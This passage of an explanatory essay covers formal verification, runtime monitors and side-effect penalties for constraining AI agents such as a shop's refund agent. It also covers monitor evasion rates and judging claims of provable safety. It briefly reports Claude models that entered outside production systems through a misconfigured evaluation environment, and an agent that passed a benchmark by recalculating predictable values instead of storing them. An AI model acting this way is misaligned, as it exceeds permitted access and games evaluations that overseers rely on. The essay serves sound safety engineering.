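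- Some used databases. Tether can detect the connection but does not model which records a query reads or changes.
- Some contained purely semantic attacks, such as a harmful change to code that the agent was allowed to edit. These break no rule about the flow of data.

Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs are excluded because they need a person or another language model to judge the content. A stricter policy that forbids all background processes and database connections could intercept many of the other excluded runs, but ordinary software development often needs both.

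The perfect score is also weaker evidence about new attacks than it seems. The researchers refined the policy by running drafts on traces from the benchmarks, although they did not use the harmful side tasks when they set the labels and permitted addresses for each task. The agents in the recorded runs were also not reacting to Tether. Since real attacks are rare, most of the runs Tether blocks in practice will be harmless. If one run in a thousand were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for every attack.

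### When the world does not follow the model

A trial run shows what a command does to a computer, but a bank or a machine may not respond as its model predicts. Control engineers have studied this problem in cars, robots and industrial plants, where the model describes physical motion and is never exactly right. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to use a verified model to derive a test that checks, at run time, whether the real system is still following the model.

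The main example is a water tank. In a version with numbers added, the tank holds 100 liters, L is the current level, and software chooses a flow f between −1 and 1 liter per second at least once every 10 seconds. The guard is f ≤ (100 − L)/10, so the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. The proof assumes that the level changes by exactly f × t after t seconds, which would be false if a valve leaked.

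A monitor that checks only for an overflow would react too late, and checking the invariant isn't enough either. Suppose the level is 90 liters and the software sets a flow of 0.5 liters per second. After 10 seconds the level should be 95 liters, but the sensor measures 97. The invariant still holds because the level is below 100. But the guard now allows a flow of 0.3 liters per second, and if the unexplained extra inflow of 0.2 liters per second continues, the tank will hold 102 liters ten seconds later.

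ModelPlex instead tests each pair of consecutive measurements. If L′ is the new level, the pair passes when all of these are true:

- −1 ≤ f ≤ (100 − L)/10
- L′ = L + f × t
- 0 ≤ t ≤ 10
- L ≥ 0 and L′ ≥ 0

The measurement of 97 liters fails the second condition. A similar test works for the refund account. From the recorded state (100, 30, 1), a settlement would leave a balance of 70 dollars and a chargeback would leave 60. If the bank reports 40, neither transition could have produced that balance, so the monitor can detect the duplicate payment. Checking the invariant would not have revealed it, because b − q is 40 with the bank's figures, which is just enough to satisfy the invariant.

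Mitsch and Platzer use a theorem prover to derive these conditions. They start with the statement that some step in the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones. The prover cannot prove this in general, because it is true of only some pairs of measurements, but it can simplify the statement. For the tank, it analyzes one pass through the control loop, replaces the equation for the changing level with its solution, L + f × t, and inserts the measured flow and time. Once only arithmetic remains, the prover discards whatever is always true, and the rest becomes the run-time test.

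Every simplification is a proof step, so a pair that passes the test must correspond to a possible step of the model. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair passes, every measured state is safe. Deriving the test this way also avoids mistakes that are easy to make by hand. For instance, the model resets its clock to 0 at the start of each step, but the clock then runs until the next measurement, so it would be a mistake for the test to require t = 0.

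ModelPlex produces three monitors from the same model.

| Monitor | When it checks | Question for the water tank | Question for the refund account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before the action | Does the guard allow this flow? | Does the guard allow this approval? |
| Model monitor | After the effect | Did the level change as predicted? | Does a settlement or a chargeback explain the new balance? |
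| Prediction monitor | Before the action | Could the tank overflow if the flow differs by the largest expected error? | Could a duplicate payment of up to 30 dollars overdraw the account? |

Most monitors for language-model agents do only what the controller monitor does. The prediction monitor protects the system until the next measurement, but it has to keep a margin. If duplicate payments between two comparisons can add up to at most 30 dollars, the guard becomes q + x + 40c + 30 ≤ b, and the shop has to leave another 30 dollars unused. With this guard, the monitor in the example would have allowed the first approval of 30 dollars and refused the second.

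These tests can be no more reliable than the measurements they use. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) stresses that measurements are the only way to check whether the model represents real effects accurately, and extends ModelPlex to systems that sensors observe only in part. Sensors are also imprecise, so a test that required exactly 95 liters would raise constant false alarms. Mitsch and Platzer include the expected error in the model and prove safety for that wider range of behavior. A bank balance has no such error, but it may be hours old. It must also come from the bank, because another copy of the shop's own data could contain the same mistake as the monitor's record.

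In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended this approach from the model to the program that runs on the machine. They used three theorem provers and tested the resulting controllers and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. The safety of such a system ultimately depends on whether the physical environment matches the model, which verified monitors check while the machine is running.

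### What to do when the test fails

When the controller monitor rejects an action, the model still applies, so the system can take another action that is safe according to the model. Someone usually writes this fallback for each system, but *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) shows that a solver can also find one by searching for any action that satisfies the controller's rules in the current state.

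A failure of the model monitor is more serious, because the rules that identify safe actions come from the model that has just proved wrong. For example, if a valve is stuck open, the command to close it is safe according to the model but has no effect on the real tank. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that the fallback is safe only if the real system stays within a known distance of the model. Without such a limit, the fallback is still the best available response, but it isn't guaranteed to be safe.

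The fallback may also come too late. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) discusses a controller that takes an unsafe action before a monitor can detect that an assumption about the environment was false. The refund account has the same problem if its fallback is the natural one, refusing all approvals until someone has found the error. This works if the real state is (40, 0, 1), since a chargeback then leaves 0 dollars, but it doesn't help if the state is (10, 0, 1). The shop therefore needs either a reserve that covers the largest likely error or a fallback that adds money to the account.

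In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer describe a different response to a failed model monitor, for learning agents that control cyber-physical systems (CPS), which are software-run machines such as cars. While the model monitor passes, the agent can choose only actions that the controller monitor allows. When the model monitor fails, their algorithm lifts this restriction, because the model no longer identifies which actions are safe. A refined version rewards the agent for reducing the difference between the model's predictions and the measurements, and in experiments this quickly brought the agent back to situations that the model covers. The algorithm gives no guarantee while the restriction is lifted. It may suit a vehicle for which no action is known to be safe, but it would be a poor choice for the refund agent, which can refuse approvals without making an overdraft more likely.

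Fulton and Platzer also describe a method that starts with several models. The system obeys the controller monitors of all the models that the measurements have not yet ruled out. If the shop didn't know whether the bank adds a 15-dollar fee to a chargeback, it could use one model with a chargeback of 40 dollars and another with 55. The monitor would hold back 55 dollars until measurements ruled out the 55-dollar model. The method protects the account only if one of the models is accurate.

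Mitsch and Platzer add that engineers should revise the model if the test fails often. But passing the test many times confirms the model only for the quantities that the system measures. The shop's account balance, for example, does not show which customer received a refund.

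## Harmful effects that no rule mentions

Suppose the shop gives the refund agent a second tool, issue(y), which sends a customer a gift card worth y dollars. After a series of complaints, the agent issues 500 dollars of gift cards. The account is in state (100, 0, 1) both before and after. The invariant b − q ≥ 40c still holds, the monitor's record agrees with the bank's, and every call passed through the boundary. But the shop has lost money, because customers can now take 500 dollars' worth of goods without paying.

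Here the rules don't cover something the owner cares about. The proof is valid and the agent's actions had exactly the effects recorded in the model, so the errors in recorded effects discussed above are not the cause. A monitor that refuses every tool the policy does not mention, like the one by Tiffany and colleagues, would have blocked the gift cards at first. But once the shop decides to permit them, someone still has to work out how many to allow and for whom.

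### A missing variable, a missing rule or a wrong meaning

The shop's rules could have failed in three ways, and each needs a different repair.

- **A variable is missing.** The state contains b, q and c but not the value of unspent gift cards. The monitor could cap a single card at 50 dollars, because that amount appears in the request, but ten cards of 50 dollars would pass. A limit on the total needs a new variable g, which issue(y) raises by y.
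- **A rule is missing.** The state includes g and the monitor records g = 500, but no rule refers to it.
- **A rule means something other than intended.** The owner, thinking of 5-dollar cards, wrote "at most ten gift cards a day". Ten cards of 50 dollars comply.

An engineer can find a missing rule by checking how much each listed variable can safely change. This won't reveal a variable that is missing from the list. A rule with the wrong meaning is even harder to notice because it looks finished. System Z satisfied a definition of security that had this fault. The best way to find such a fault is to try the rule on concrete cases and ask the owner about the results.

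In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in which an agent had to speed up a key–value store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test. The benchmark used predictable values, so the new program recalculated them when asked and never stored them. The researchers admit that they had not thought to require a store to keep the values its users supply.

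### Listing what an action changes

Researchers have studied the difficulty of writing down an action's effects since 1969, when McCarthy and Hayes published *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to prove in logic that a person could look up a telephone number and then make a call. The proof needed an extra statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. They noted that with n actions and m facts that can change, a description might need m × n statements about what stays the same, which is known as the *frame problem*.

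The refund model already contains such statements. Its three transitions and three variables give nine equations, four of which, such as c′ = c, mean only that a value does not change. Adding the transition issue(y) and the variable g brings the total to 16 equations, 10 of which are of this kind.

The usual remedy is a default. STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, gives each action a list of facts that it makes true and a list of facts that it makes false. If s is the set of facts true before action a, then the next state, in the notation of Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, is

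γ(s, a) = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Anything that appears on neither list stays the same. This saves writing, but it is a risky default for a safety model because omitting an effect amounts to claiming that it doesn't happen. In Lamport's notation, an omitted variable may take any value, so leaving b′ out of issue(y) makes the proof that b ≥ 0 fail. The engineers lose time, but the shop loses no money. Neither notation accounts for effects on a variable that nobody has included in the model.

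**Indirect effects.** An action can also change things through its consequences. Moving a box moves its contents, and issuing a gift card puts the shop in debt to a customer, even though the software only saved a code. Since the 1980s, researchers have called the task of accounting for such effects the *ramification problem*.

The shop could list every indirect effect under every action, but the list would be long and easy to get wrong. It could instead adopt a general law that defines its debts as q + g and requires the account to cover them, along with the possible chargeback. The guard on issue(y) then becomes q + g + y + 40c ≤ b, and approve(x) needs g in its guard too. At the start, the agent could issue at most 60 dollars of cards, and the monitor would refuse the 500. The law also covers tools added later. If the shop adds another way to create gift cards, the debt rises with g without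 anyone updating a list. The default "no change unless listed" must then apply only to basic variables such as q and g. If it also applied to the debt itself, the model would require the debt to both rise and stay the same.

**Conditions for success.** McCarthy later described the *qualification problem*, the difficulty of stating every condition under which an action has its intended result. In the standard example, a car fails to start because someone has put a potato in its exhaust pipe. A sensible person wouldn't list that condition in advance, and any list would leave out others.

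The harm from a forgotten condition depends on what the action is for. If approve(30) fails for an unlisted reason and the monitor counts it anyway, q is too high and the monitor is stricter than necessary. Suppose the shop can also cancel a gift card, and the monitor lowers g as soon as the request goes out. If the customer has already spent the card, the cancellation fails, g is too low and the agent can issue more than it should. A cautious model therefore assumes that every costly action succeeds, and that a protective action may have failed until someone confirms that it worked.

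### Why neither gap can generally be certified closed

Krentsel and colleagues describe software development as a loop in which a developer or an agent revises an implementation P until an evaluator E accepts it:

E(P, R, M) = pass

R is the set of recorded requirements and M is the model of the environment. The requirement gap is the difference between R and I, what the people responsible actually want. The model gap is the difference between M and W, the real world. Krentsel and colleagues add an *evaluation gap*, which arises when E accepts an implementation that violates R within M, for example because the tests missed a case. A sound proof can close the evaluation gap but not the other two, because its inputs include neither I nor W.

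In these terms, a missing or misleading rule about gift cards is a requirement gap. The missing variable g is first a model gap, because M leaves out a debt that exists in W. Without g, nobody can then state the requirement. The two gaps also need separate fixes. Less predictable test values would have made the benchmark for the key–value store more realistic, but R would still not have required the store to keep anything.

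Could anyone certify that the requirement gap is closed? That would mean showing that R permits exactly the behavior the people responsible would accept. Krentsel and colleagues consider asking those people to judge every possible run, and give several reasons why this fails:

- People can often judge a concrete case but cannot state the general rule behind their judgement.
- They find out what they want by watching the system. Someone may see the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund.
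- Listing all the relevant runs would require a complete description of the world, which is the problem of the model gap again.

A program that predicts people's judgements could match every recorded judgement and still be wrong about the next case, so it would not solve the problem of harmful effects that no rule mentions.

One argument about the gap between the model M and the world W is that reasoning inside M cannot reveal what M omits. Someone can enlarge M, but the larger model may also omit something. Testing directly in W avoids the model, but some conditions are too expensive or dangerous to try, and others don't exist yet. The world also changes, partly in response to the software.

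These arguments rule out the known routes to certification one by one, so they are strong but don't prove that certification is impossible. The argument about the model is hard to avoid in an open environment, but the argument about requirements sets a higher standard than safety needs. R can prevent harm even if it refuses some acceptable behavior, as long as it permits nothing unacceptable. If g can never exceed 20 dollars, the shop can lose at most 20 dollars' worth of goods on unspent cards at any one time, whatever the agent's reasons for issuing them. The owner can add a second limit on the total issued each month, and then has to judge two numbers instead of every possible card.

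This only partly solves the problem, because the limits cover only gift cards. Someone still has to know every other way the agent could cost the shop money. That knowledge is a claim about the world, so the uncertainty has moved from the requirement to the model. Refusing too much can also be unacceptable, for instance if a customer has a legal right to a refund.

Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception when both the intent and the relevant world have explicit bounds. Their example is a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If people want only the output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, they can write exactly that requirement as R, and M can contain all 65,536 pairs and the fixed rules of Boolean logic. This closes both gaps, but only for this property. The circuit's timing, power consumption and behavior at high temperatures need further requirements and a larger model. Formal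 mathematics is similar. When a computer checks a proof, the rules of the proof system are the whole relevant world, although someone may still have formalized the original conjecture incorrectly.

The exception requires a narrower claim, which engineers can often choose to make. "The shop's database never records more than 20 dollars of unspent gift cards" is fairly close to the adder because it concerns data and code the shop controls, unlike "The agent never causes the shop a loss."

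Krentsel and colleagues argue that agents make both gaps more dangerous, because an agent that tries many versions against a fixed evaluator tends to find whatever R leaves out. A gap can also matter without such a search. In three of 141,006 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and entered the production systems of three organizations. The models had been told in their instructions that there was no internet access. Krentsel and colleagues point out that nothing required the models to stop and report when their surroundings contradicted this.

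Since certification is generally impossible, they recommend narrowing the gaps continuously. A new version first runs on recorded or simulated cases, then alongside the real system without affecting it, then for a small group of users, and only later for everyone. When someone rejects what the system did, engineers revise R, M or E as well as the program. This process would probably reveal the gift-card problem after a few cards, but it is much less reassuring when even the first failure would do serious harm.

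### Turning prose into formal rules

Most shop owners cannot write a guard in formal logic, and large organizations have hundreds of pages of policy, so developers use language models to translate prose into formal rules. The resulting rule can have valid syntax but the wrong meaning.

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues call this step the bottleneck. They cite Planetarium, a benchmark that Zuo and colleagues published in July 2024 for translation into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations were semantically correct. The lower figure is for GPT-4o with no extra training, and the higher is for the open-weight model Gemma 2 27B after training on examples of the task.

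Each model in that study received an English description and a file defining the possible actions, and had to write a second file with the starting situation and the goal. The tasks involved stacking blocks, moving balls with a robot and painting floor tiles. Zuo and colleagues scored each answer by turning it and a reference answer into graphs and checking whether the graphs matched after renaming the objects, so different ways of writing the same problem counted as correct.

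Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve. Most of them described a solvable but wrong problem, so a successful plan is poor evidence that the translation was faithful. Many of the errors arose because the models kept adding object types that the supplied definitions did not use, which had little to do with misunderstanding the task. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these types.

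The figure is now more than two years old, and it concerns planning problems rather than safety rules. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on problems from Planetarium and AutoPlanBench, another collection, and gave it up to two chances to repair each answer. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on an easier task, translating only the goal. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-6-Luna write access rules in Cedar, the authorization language described above, both directly and with the paper's own system.

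| Task | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, 2024 study | GPT-4o | 24.8% |
| Planetarium, 2024 study | Gemma 2 27B, trained on the task | 34.2% |
| Planetarium, 2026 study | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7%, or 41.7% with one worked example |
| AutoPlanBench, three types of problem | GPT-4.1-mini | 84.2%, or 71.4% with one worked example |
| Goals only | Six models | 92–96% |
| Cedar policies, written directly | GPT-6-Luna | 66.0% |
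| Cedar policies, written with AutoCedar | GPT-6-Luna | 89.0% |

No single percentage describes how well language models translate requirements, because the same model scored from 27% to 84% depending on the collection of problems. Performance was worst on problems involving time and quantities, where GPT-4.1-mini never reproduced the reference answer without an example and did so in 6.7% of cases with one. Rosa and colleagues caution that an answer differing from the reference may still describe the task correctly. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model, but they report that answers from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also often passed the automatic checks without matching the reference.

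As one of their checks, the researchers used a language model to compare each answer with the original description. When they examined 24 of its judgments by hand, they agreed with 13. Three of the 12 answers it had accepted misdescribed the task, and 8 of the 12 it had rejected described it accurately. A second language model can catch some mistakes, but this one could not replace a person who knows what the rules are for.

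Balyo and colleagues at the planning company Filuta AI tested something close to the missing-variable problem. Half of their 90 goals couldn't be expressed with the definitions supplied, and the right answer was to say so. The models invented a formal goal for only 2 to 4 of these 45. That is encouraging, because a model asked to limit gift cards in a system without g should report that the rule can't be written. But the prompt warned the models about such cases, after an earlier version had led to many invented goals.

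Before a policy is written, AutoCedar has a language model write each requirement as a small piece of logic, and a reviewer approves the pieces one at a time. The software uses the approved pieces to calculate *floors*, which are requests the policy must allow, and *ceilings*, which are limits on what it may allow. A language model then writes the policy, and a solver checks it against every floor and ceiling. If a check fails, the solver returns a request that the policy handles wrongly, and the language model tries again.

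Vatsa and colleagues illustrate the need for review with a musician who shares an album with her band. A rule that lets anyone with the role "band member" download the tracks also admits members of every other band, although it looks right. The correct rule admits only members of the band that made the album, so the system's definitions must record who is in which band. No later check could detect the faulty rule, because every check would use the same definitions.

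The researchers compared the results with 200 reference policies that they had compiled separately. AutoCedar's policy permitted exactly the right requests in 178 cases, and three runs did not finish. The other 19 policies satisfied all their own floors and ceilings but differed from the reference because the target was wrong, so these errors were all in the requirement gap. In 17 of these cases, a floor required the policy to allow something it should have refused. The descriptions were clearer than most real documents because a language model had written them from structured specifications.

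The researchers tested individual requests on requirements from three real document collections, covering health care, university courses and conference management. AutoCedar's definitions could express 270 of the 316 requests, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. It could not express the other 46, far more than the two it decided wrongly, although some of the 46 came from statements in the documents about workflow rather than access. When GPT-6-Luna wrote everything directly, its definitions could express 253 requests, but its policies decided only 109 of them correctly.

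AutoCedar might not have caught the gift cards. It builds floors and ceilings only for actions that the requirements document allows or restricts. Cedar refuses other actions by default, but if the language model wrote a rule broad enough to permit them, no check would reject that rule.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) show in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* how hard it is to judge generated rules without such a reference. They used Gemini 3 Pro to turn an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar, added rules from the code of an existing tool server, and replayed recorded runs. Earlier researchers had written checks for 23 of the 88 rules by hand. In ordinary tasks where those checks had prevented every violation they covered, the Cedar rules still blocked 167 of 300 runs. Mondl and colleagues, who work for the company Sondera, attribute this to the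 Cedar rules covering more of the policy. But the Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and a policy that refused every change would have scored slightly higher. The study measured how much the rules covered, but not whether the agent could still do its work, so the result doesn't show that the translation was right.

### Penalizing side effects in general

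Designers can try to make an agent avoid unnecessary changes of any kind, instead of listing harms. Two well-known proposals do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward that the agent learns to maximize.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how many possibilities an action destroys. For a state s and a possible later state x, the reachability is

R(s; x) = max over π of E[γ^N]

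Here π is a way of choosing actions, N is the number of steps it takes to get from s to x, and E is the average over chance events. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so states that take longer to reach count for less. With γ = 1, the formula gives the highest achievable probability of ever reaching x. The penalty compares the actual state s with a baseline s*, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

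d(s, s*) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s*; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x in the set S. The agent is penalized only for states that have become harder to reach, and its reward falls by d times a chosen weight.

Applied to the refund account, this formula penalizes an ordinary refund more than issuing gift cards. Assume the version without a chargeback, which has 5,151 reachable states, and γ = 1. Assume also that the agent can always act before the next settlement and that the bank always settles eventually. If the agent does nothing, all 5,151 states stay reachable. After approve(30), the account can still reach the 71 states with b = 100 and q of at least 30, and the 2,556 states in which b is at most 70. The other 2,524 can no longer be reached, so a 30-dollar refund has a penalty of about 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Issuing 500 dollars of gift cards has a penalty of 0 because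 it doesn't change b, q or c. If the state included g, the formula would penalize the gift cards without anyone writing a rule about them, so this approach can make up for a missing rule only if the state includes the variable that the action changes.

Experiments in small grid worlds showed that the agent's behavior depends heavily on the baseline. In one experiment, food moves along a conveyor belt toward a person who wants to eat it. An agent that compares outcomes with the starting state takes the food off the belt to stop the person eating it, because eating is an irreversible change. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted avoids this but causes another problem. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The "stepwise" baseline in the title compares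 each action with doing nothing at that step, and avoided both problems.

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in 2019, measures changes in what the agent could achieve. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

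Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

divided by a scaling factor and multiplied by a chosen weight. The absolute value matters, because it makes the agent pay for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. This discourages it from acquiring power that its task doesn't need. The method worked in small grid worlds. In 2020, Turner and other colleagues applied it to SafeLife, a larger environment with patterns that are easily disrupted, and found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects at a modest cost in performance.

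In the shop, an auxiliary goal such as keeping goods in stock could reveal the problem with the gift cards, because customers will exchange them for goods. But the agent would have to predict that exchange, which brings back the ramification problem.

Both methods have known weaknesses. Looking only at the state right after an action misses delayed effects, such as a chargeback next week, so the comparison has to follow both possible futures. Stuart Armstrong has argued that an agent could build a second agent to act for it while keeping its own measured abilities unchanged. The weight on the penalty is also hard to set, because a small one permits harm and a large one stops useful work. Since the penalty is one term in a sum, a large enough reward can outweigh it. The penalty therefore cannot establish an invariant, whereas a limit on g can. Designers could still use such a measure to flag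 actions with unexpectedly wide effects and so find candidates for new rules.

### Can a model cover harm in the physical and social world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the refund proof's method on a much larger scale. A *world model* describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may give an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. In the notation of Krentsel and colleagues, these three components are M, R and E, so the proposal depends on how small the two gaps can become when the harm is, for example, a new pathogen instead of an overdrawn account.

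Andrew Dickson doubts that they can become small enough. In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that a proof is about symbols, and that for the most serious threats nobody has a model detailed enough for a proof to establish much about the world. Proving that a molecule is harmless, for example, would require a model of the human body that biologists cannot build, and measurements of a particular body that nobody can take. He also points out that anyone can check a proof about code on their own computer, but the owner of a physical machine may have altered it since the proof, so the machine has to be inspected repeatedly for the guarantee to hold.

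Supporters reply that a model does not have to be exact. It can include a range of possible behavior, and the proof holds as long as the real system stays within that range. The refund guard does this when it allows for a chargeback that may never come. This is a good answer where someone can justify the range, but for a poorly understood process, a range wide enough to be credible may rule out every useful action.

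They also propose applying the method to particular tasks instead of to everything an AI system might do. Tegmark and Omohundro, in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), go further and suggest rebuilding parts of the world so that they are easier to reason about, for example with hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets set rules. This would turn an open setting into something closer to the bounded exception. It helps only with harms that can't happen without such hardware, and it doesn't settle who writes the rules.

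The two sides disagree partly because they have different claims in mind. Dickson's objections are much stronger against a guarantee that a general-purpose system will not harm people by any route than against a guarantee that a controller keeps a machine within measured limits. The arguments of Krentsel and colleagues support him on the first guarantee.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, took up the narrower version in 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme, designed by Dalrymple and announced with £59 million in funding, set out to build mathematical tools for world models and to test verified AI controllers in areas such as energy networks. Engineers can measure a power network's voltage and load and already know its safe limits, but nobody has a comparable measure for whether a message from the refund agent has misled a customer.

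## Judging a claim that an agent is provably constrained

Suppose a supplier tells the shop that its refund agent provably cannot overdraw the account. The supplier may have proved b ≥ 0 for a model of the whole refund system or for one component, or may only have tested the monitor and used "provably" loosely. An assessor can find out which by asking a series of questions, starting with what the theorem states, because the other answers hardly matter if it concerns the wrong property.

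### What does the proof establish, and about which model?

A supplier who claims that an agent is provably constrained can best support the claim by providing the exact theorem, the model's variables and transitions, the assumptions, and the files for rerunning the proof. "Our agent uses formal verification" is poor support because it names a method without identifying what the supplier proved. A theorem about one component is also poor support if the supplier presents it as a theorem about the whole product.

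A loss at Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows how much can depend on exactly what a claim states. Balancer runs as a set of *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold money and change their records only according to their code. Anyone may propose a transaction, and the contract carries it out if the code allows it. Smart contracts are therefore a working example of limiting untrusted users to permitted transitions.

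On November 3, 2025, attackers drained several of Balancer's pools with transactions that the code allowed at every step. Each pool holds several currencies and calculates prices from their balances. The code first converts the balances to a common scale, and according to Rekt's *Balancer*, it always rounded the results down, even where it should have rounded up. Such errors are usually tiny, but they matter when the numbers are small. Rounding 1,000,000.9 down to 1,000,000 changes it by less than one part in a million, while rounding 9.9 down to 9 changes it by 9%. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) explains that carefully chosen combinations of trades pushed down the calculated price of a pool's own token. The attackers then repeatedly profited from the false price.

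Estimates of the loss differ. Barda and colleagues put it at $128.64 million, while Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) gives more than $100 million. According to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, Balancer's own report gives $121.1 million, of which Balancer and its helpers protected or recovered $45.7 million. Some totals, such as OpenZeppelin's $120 million or more (2025) and the $125 million or more in BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026), also include losses at other exchanges that had copied the code.

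Certora (2025), which worked with Balancer for four years, writes that every version of Balancer went through several audits and formal verification, and traces the loss to a rounding error. BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that Certora had proved important solvency properties in 2022, but that these proofs did not cover the direction of rounding in the scaling code. If this secondhand account is right, the pools could lose the money even if every theorem was true.

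BlockEden.xyz also counts more than ten audits, but the number is of little use without knowing what they covered. OpenZeppelin reviewed versions from before the flaw existed. In October 2021, the security company Trail of Bits reported the rounding problem in a related type of pool, but could not tell whether it was exploitable and marked its severity as undetermined. In September 2022, the company reviewed the type of pool that attackers later drained, but the review did not cover the library containing the faulty arithmetic. An assessor should therefore ask which version and which files each proof or audit covered.

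### Does every effect pass through the monitor?

A good answer lists every credential, network connection and tool the agent can access, and reports attempts to bypass the monitor. Testers should make these attempts from the agent's process and with its permissions, and each attempt should fail. Records from the receiving end provide a further check. For example, if a bank has paid a refund that doesn't appear in the monitor's log, some route bypasses the monitor.

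Instructing the agent to use only approved tools is not enough, because the shop then has to trust the agent again. A proof alone isn't enough either, since even Moon and Varshney's containment theorem assumes that no effect bypasses the interface.

### What is in the trusted base?

The supplier should be able to name each component the proof relies on, give its version and explain how it was tested. A supplier who says the proof depends only on the hardware has probably overlooked something, as the record of verified software suggests.

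In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs, but the researchers still found 16 bugs.

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A client could hide extra commands inside a request |
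| Specification | 2 | A check was true whatever the program did |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Protocols, the core of the verified systems | 0 | – |

The text of the study mentions four bugs in the tools, but its itemized list contains three, which fits the total of 16.

Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer made servers crash or hang. Another made Chapar apply an update again when the network duplicated a message, much as the shop's payment system queued one refund twice. Verified code could fail too. When one of Verdi's servers had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the servers ran out of a type of memory that the proof did not cover.

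The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is good evidence for verification, because Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and specifically included such bugs. They also sampled one year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, and 12 of those 555 bugs were in protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, their explanation for the difference is plausible. A verified component can violate a proved property only if its developers make one mistake in the code and a matching one in the specification or the verifier.

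The faulty parts at the boundary of what the proofs covered were typically only a few hundred lines long, so they take little work to test. The researchers built a toolkit to test them, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, has a similar record. Researchers tested it and ten other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs, and looked for cases in which the compiled programs behaved differently. According to Fonseca and colleagues, the tests revealed more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. Some of CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part that processed the source text. Others arose because its model of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. Regehr, one of the testers, writes that the team could not find any bugs in the code that the latest version generated, but that confidence in CompCert still depends on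 correct formal descriptions of C and the processor.

Researchers can also remove a component from the trusted base. In *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild*, Regehr describes how researchers did this for seL4, a small operating system kernel with a proof about its C code. They translated both the C code and the compiled machine code into logic and proved that the machine code refines the C code, so the guarantee no longer depends on the compiler. Regehr notes that seL4 is fairly small and uses only a subset of C, so the method may be harder to apply to ordinary software.

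The trusted base also includes whoever supplies the facts a rule depends on. In April 2026, an attacker took $292 million from a contract belonging to KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service. Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services, explains in *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) that the contract worked as its designers intended. It released money when an outside signer had confirmed a message from another blockchain. KelpDAO relied on a single signer, which the attacker had compromised. In the shop, whatever signals to the monitor that the dispute period has ended has the same kind of power, because that signal releases the 40-dollar reserve.

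### Could a monitor that refuses everything satisfy the rule?

If the monitor refuses every refund, the supplier's claim is true but useless. A rule can also be *vacuously* true, which means it is true because the case it covers never occurs. For example, "Every refund above 500 dollars carries a manager's mark" is true of any system that can't pay out more than 100 dollars.

Sometimes the check itself cannot fail. In one of Chapar's test programs, a user uploads a photo and then a post about it. Anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo, but the program mistakenly checked for the post again instead of the photo. In IronFleet, a tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message and missed a second one reporting that the prover had crashed, so it reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood.

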